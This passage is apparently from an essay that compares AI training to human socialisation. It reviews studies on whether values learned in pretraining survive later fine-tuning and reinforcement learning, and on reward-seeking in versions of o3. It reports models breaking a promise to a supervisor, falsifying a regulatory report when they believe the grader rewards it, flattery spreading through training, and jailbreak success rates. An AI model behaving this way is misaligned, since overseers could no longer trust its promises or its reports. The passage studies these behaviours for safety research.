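Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, asked whether the loss depends on the subject of the later training. They started with a Llama model that had been midtrained on 3,000 rows of text about compassion for animals. They then trained copies of it on either general helpfulness or programming, using supervised fine-tuning for some copies and reinforcement learning for others. All the later training was in English.

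| Later training | Animal compassion, English questions | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Helpfulness, 5,000 examples | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Programming, 5,000 examples | 65.2% | 48.6% |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts | 15.4% | – |
| Programming, reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts | 30.3% | – |

Fine-tuning on programming did not measurably lower the English score, while fine-tuning on helpfulness lowered it by about 40 per cent. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness examples interfere with the earlier training because both concern how to advise people, whereas programming mostly uses other parts of the model. One of their test questions came from a farmer troubled by several hundred wild horses. The helpfulness-trained model explained how to get permits for a cull and what it would cost. The programming-trained model also listed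 culling first, but mentioned that this is hard to do humanely and suggested fertility control and rehoming.

With reinforcement learning, even training on programming halved the score. The helpfulness and programming versions used different reward models as well as different prompts, so the gap between them might not come from the subject matter. Only supervised fine-tuning results, from one model, support the advice to protect a value by training on code.

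It is also unclear how much of the drop was a loss of compassion. The test included control questions on whether a model avoids showing concern for things that can't feel. The helpfulness-trained model scored 22 per cent on these, compared with 56 per cent before the later training and 78 per cent after training on programming. A model that had only become more callous should do well on such questions, so the helpfulness data may have made its answers worse in general. That dataset, Dolly, has known errors and careless answers.

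A second test, of moral reasoning under uncertainty, adds little because its two English results differ so much that it is hard to rely on either. In one run, the programming-trained model beat the helpfulness-trained one by 25.5 points on 67 English questions. In another run on the English questions, its lead was 2.8 points and not statistically significant. Seawell and colleagues use the first figure to argue that helpfulness training damages moral reasoning in English but not across languages.

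Further training caused all of these losses, not the passage of time. The human studies can't separate the two, because participants spent the months or years before follow-up learning other things from other people, as the Norwegian recruits did in their new squads. If people resemble models in this respect, what they did after a programme may matter more than how long ago it ended. For example, a man who leaves a monastery to write software might keep more of what he learned there than one who goes into sales.

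### Values from the start of pretraining

Minder and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of early and late training so far. They trained their early and late models to predict the same first-person comments on pretraining documents, so the amount of commentary was equal, unlike in Tice and colleagues' study. However, the late model was trained on each annotated document twice, and its final stage had almost three times as many steps as the early model's.

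Before post-training, the early comments seemed to have very little effect. The researchers tested the models on situations with four possible responses, only one of which fitted the constitution behind the comments. The model with early comments chose that response 52.1 per cent of the time and an ordinary model 49.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After identical post-training, the scores were 66.7 and 55.2 per cent. On dilemmas in which an AI could deceive someone or seize power, the advantage of the model with early comments grew from 2.8 points to 18.2.

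This is the reverse of fade-out, because tests of the base models alone would have suggested that the comments had failed. The pattern seems to fit Schein's expectation that a new outlook lasts when the people around a convert confirm it. Here the confirmation came from post-training on answers that another model had written from the same constitution and in a similar voice. For a model that had received the comments both early and late, jailbreaks succeeded 39 per cent of the time after post-training on ordinary answers to the same prompts, and 12 per cent of the time after post-training on the constitution-based answers.

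Some values carried over without any confirmation in post-training. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions to which the article applied. The early model still cited it, at 21 per cent of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. The early model can only have learned about that article in pretraining, though citing a rule is much weaker evidence of a value than following it.

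On the dilemmas, early comments beat late ones by about 19 points, whereas Tice and colleagues had found little difference between documents added late and documents added throughout. The results may differ because the tests required different kinds of learning. Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems in situations like the ones in their test, and late training may be enough to teach that. Minder and colleagues' comments never mentioned the dilemmas, so the model had to extend general principles to new cases. With 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the pretraining text, early comments had an advantage of only about 4 points on the dilemmas, but two model sizes, with one run of each model, are too few to establish a trend.

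The project's results on jailbreaks have changed since its preliminary report. In the full study, late comments protected models at least as well as early ones, whereas Minder, Jiao and colleagues had first found that a small model with late comments was easier to attack than one with early comments. The preliminary report also found that early comments gave no protection if post-training used a different marker for the assistant's turn. In the full study, the marker mattered little and the style of the answers mattered much more.

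Early values weren't better in every respect, since the ordinary model made the fewest bad choices on dilemmas about whether an AI should accept correction from humans. This result is tentative because there were far fewer of these dilemmas than of those about deception, but a method for making values hard to remove ought to be tested on whether models still accept correction. Minder and colleagues also conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. That goes beyond their evidence, which comes from one kind of supervised fine-tuning on small models. Bhatia and colleagues had moved models' stances by tens of points with fine-tuning alone.

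Finally, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 examples about chemistry. All of them became worse at following the constitution, though the models that had received early comments still followed it better than the others. Refusals weakened far more. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, with no clear advantage for the models with early comments. Removing the models' internal signal for refusal had a similar result. It severely weakened their refusals but left most of the early-comment models' lead in values.

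Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training prevented most of the damage. The nearest human equivalent is aftercare, which halved returns to prison in Sacks and colleagues' trial. Aftercare is much easier to arrange for a model, because the developer chooses what goes into the next round of training.

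## Post-training that is no longer brief

The comparison with boot camp assumes that post-training is small. It was small for Olmo 3 and nearly every other model discussed so far, but some developers now spend far more on it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published some of the clearest figures. Its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 lists about 2.66 million processor-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2 per cent as many. DeepSeek later reported using about 147,000 processor-hours, 5.5 per cent of the pretraining total, to turn the same base model into R1, which reasons at length before it answers. A year after V3, it reported that post-training DeepSeek-V3.2 took more than 10 per cent as much computing as pretraining. By then, xAI had said that it ran the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

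The most extreme cases come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models. For its Composer 1.5 model, Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model as before, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Plushcap's summary of the company's announcement. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports that this post-training took more computation than pretraining the base model had. Cursor says on its website that 85 per cent of the computation for a later model, Composer 2.5, went into "additional training and RL". If the other 15 per cent was the base model's pretraining, the later training used about 5.7 times as much computation as pretraining.

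| Model | Later training as a share of pretraining | What the later training includes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | Post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5% | Mostly reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 10% | Post-training |
| Composer 1.5 | More than 100% | Post-training |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Additional training and reinforcement learning |

The last row probably overstates post-training. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* how Cursor trained that earlier model. It first continued the pretraining of an open model, Kimi K2.5, on a mix that emphasized code, and then started reinforcement learning. If Cursor did the same for Composer 2.5, some of the 85 per cent was closer to midtraining. Cursor also builds on base models that other companies have paid to pretrain, so it can spend most of its budget on the later stages. The largest developers rarely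 publish a breakdown, and their ratios may be lower.

### Skills and values

Most of this growth seems to have gone into skills. Composer is a coding model, and DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on problems with checkable answers. Training meant to shape values may have grown much less, in which case it is now a smaller share of all training. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computation on pretraining, 1 on values and 9 on skills, then raises the amount for skills to 1,000. Post-training rises from about 1 per cent of the total to about 50 per cent, while training on values falls from about 0.1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

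The lessons in values then have to survive a second long training as well as the first. There is some reason to worry, because in Seawell and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on programming halved the model's score for compassion towards animals. But Jagadeesh and colleagues improved a model's conduct on many unrelated tests by devoting just 5 per cent of its reinforcement-learning data to beneficial traits. A small amount of training in values can apparently have a broad effect when a developer mixes it into the long training instead of finishing it beforehand.

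### How much can a pass or fail teach?

Computation is a poor measure of how much a model learns from reinforcement learning. Suppose the model writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning and code, and then a program runs some tests and returns a pass or a fail. If the model passes a share $p$ of the time, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is one bit when the model passes half the time, and about 0.08 bits when it passes once in a hundred attempts. In pretraining, the model would compare 30,000 predictions with 30,000 real tokens, and for less computation, because it wouldn't have to write the text first. At two bits per token, that is 60,000 bits. Most of those bits are accidents of wording that aren't worth learning, so the true gap is smaller, but it is probably still very large.

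Two studies of what reinforcement learning changes fit this argument. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it often works by matching each problem to a suitable strategy the model saw in pretraining, and that improving those strategies was sometimes less important. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a "rank-1" part of the change in the parameters, the simplest kind of change to a table of numbers, captured most of the gain in reasoning. In a table with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 change can alter all 16.8 million entries but takes only 8,192 numbers to describe.

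Even a little information can change a model's conduct a great deal. A million attempts at one bit each provide at most 125 kilobytes, but the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed only a 545-byte program to do well at school mathematics. A single pass also makes every token of a successful attempt more probable, and the improved model then tries things it would hardly ever have tried before. The low information content is therefore a good reason not to treat Composer 1.5 as having had a second upbringing as rich as its first, but it gives little reason to expect the model's dispositions to stay the same, since a disposition such as "work out what the grader wants" takes very few bits to specify.

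### Later versions of o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether long reinforcement learning produces that disposition, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader (whatever scores its output) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because it behaves identically to a model that acts on its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards the intended conduct.

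The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed. They wrote thousands of documents in the style of news articles, textbooks and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards a certain feature $f$ while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy produces the feature, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the measure is

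$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each party prefers, so the model had no examples of AI behavior to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI had saved these versions at successive points in one run of reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. For most of the tests, the feature was trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The versions' preferences changed comparatively little when two of the other authorities conflicted.

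In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87 per cent rate of breaking its word was close to its rate before it saw the documents, so they didn't teach it to do this. Its conduct changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same widening gap.

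Later versions might simply absorb documents better, or remember more of them because they reason for longer. The results for pairs without the grader are evidence against this, because better memory should have widened those gaps too. The honesty tests lack that check because they only set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. When the researchers put clues about a grader directly into the prompt, the early and late versions reasoned aloud about it about equally often, in 30 to 32 per cent of attempts, which is harder to reconcile with a steep rise. Højmark and colleagues distrust such tests because a capable model may suspect a trap, and they recorded some models reasoning that they should side with users because the graders would be checking for that.

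The method did detect a difference in models that Redwood Research, a safety group, had separately trained to cheat on programming tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account for OpenAI's alignment blog, reports that the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points to 86 in one of these models. A second cheating model changed much less.

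But all the evidence that the tendency grows with training comes from a single run, and the first attempt to reproduce it in another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and found no such effect. Olmo 3 had little post-training, so it may not have had enough to become a reward-seeker. However, Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean that training on the documents hadn't worked.

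### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach and borrows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

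$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $z$ is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $w$ is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, and a bar marks an average. Suppose a model flatters the user in 30 per cent of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the rest. If training reinforces only successes, flattery rises to about 34 per cent after one round. The grader need not have looked for flattery at all, and flattery need not have caused the successes. It only has to occur alongside whatever did.

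Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. As a rough illustration, suppose again that each lesson makes a disposition 1 per cent more likely relative to its rivals. A good habit for one type of task that starts at odds of 9 to 1 against needs about 220 lessons on that type to reach even odds. Reward-seeking that starts at a million to one against needs about 1,400, but lessons on any type of task count towards it. With two types of task, the specific habits need about 440 lessons altogether, fewer than reward-seeking does. With a hundred types they need about 22,000, so reward-seeking reaches even odds before most of them do.

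*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a more careful toy model, although in its model the variety needed rises faster as initial reward-seeking gets rarer. The o3 results don't test the prediction, because the later versions got more training in the same run rather than more varied training with the same amount of computation. The prediction is awkward for developers, who would normally add variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks.

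Both calculations assume that a rare strategy can easily get started. In practice, reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, and a strategy that turns up once in a million attempts may not be tried before a more common one has taken over. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, explores this and other "rich-get-richer" effects. Geodesic focuses on the alignment-relevant properties a model has when heavy reinforcement learning begins. If early leads grow, long post-training could make the alignment prior matter more than it did when post-training was short. Researchers could test this by giving models with different priors, like those of Tice and colleagues, the same long reinforcement learning and measuring the grader gap at intervals.

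### An inmate or an employee?

The late version of o3 looks a little like one of Goffman's inmates, who worked out what the staff rewarded because the staff decided when they went home. Its honesty in that test depended on who was rewarding it, which is closer to compliance than to internalization. Højmark and colleagues also see a risk that training against bad conduct may mainly teach a reward-seeker which conduct is being inspected. Sullivan saw the same risk in hospital patients who learned to hide their symptoms.

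An inmate arrives with his own goals and studies the staff to achieve them. In o3, however, sensitivity to the grader grew during training, so training may have created the motive as well as the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal, and only the second is much like a prisoner waiting for his release date. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as wanting reward and carry different risks.

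Prisoners and models also differ after release. A discharged prisoner knows that the staff have stopped watching and can drop the act, but a model may keep looking for a grader in ordinary use. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

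When post-training is this long, a career is a better human comparison than a boot camp. A police recruit may get a few days of ethics at the academy and then spend twenty years in a force that promotes people for making arrests. The promotions would probably shape him more than the ethics course did, and we couldn't learn much about what sort of officer he becomes from studies of how quickly the course fades. Long-running jobs seem to change people. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler interviewed American men in 1964 and again in 1974, and concluded that complex work made them more intellectually flexible. They also found that flexible men moved into more complex work, so part of what looked like the effect of the job was the men's own choice of job, whereas a model can't choose or leave its tasks.
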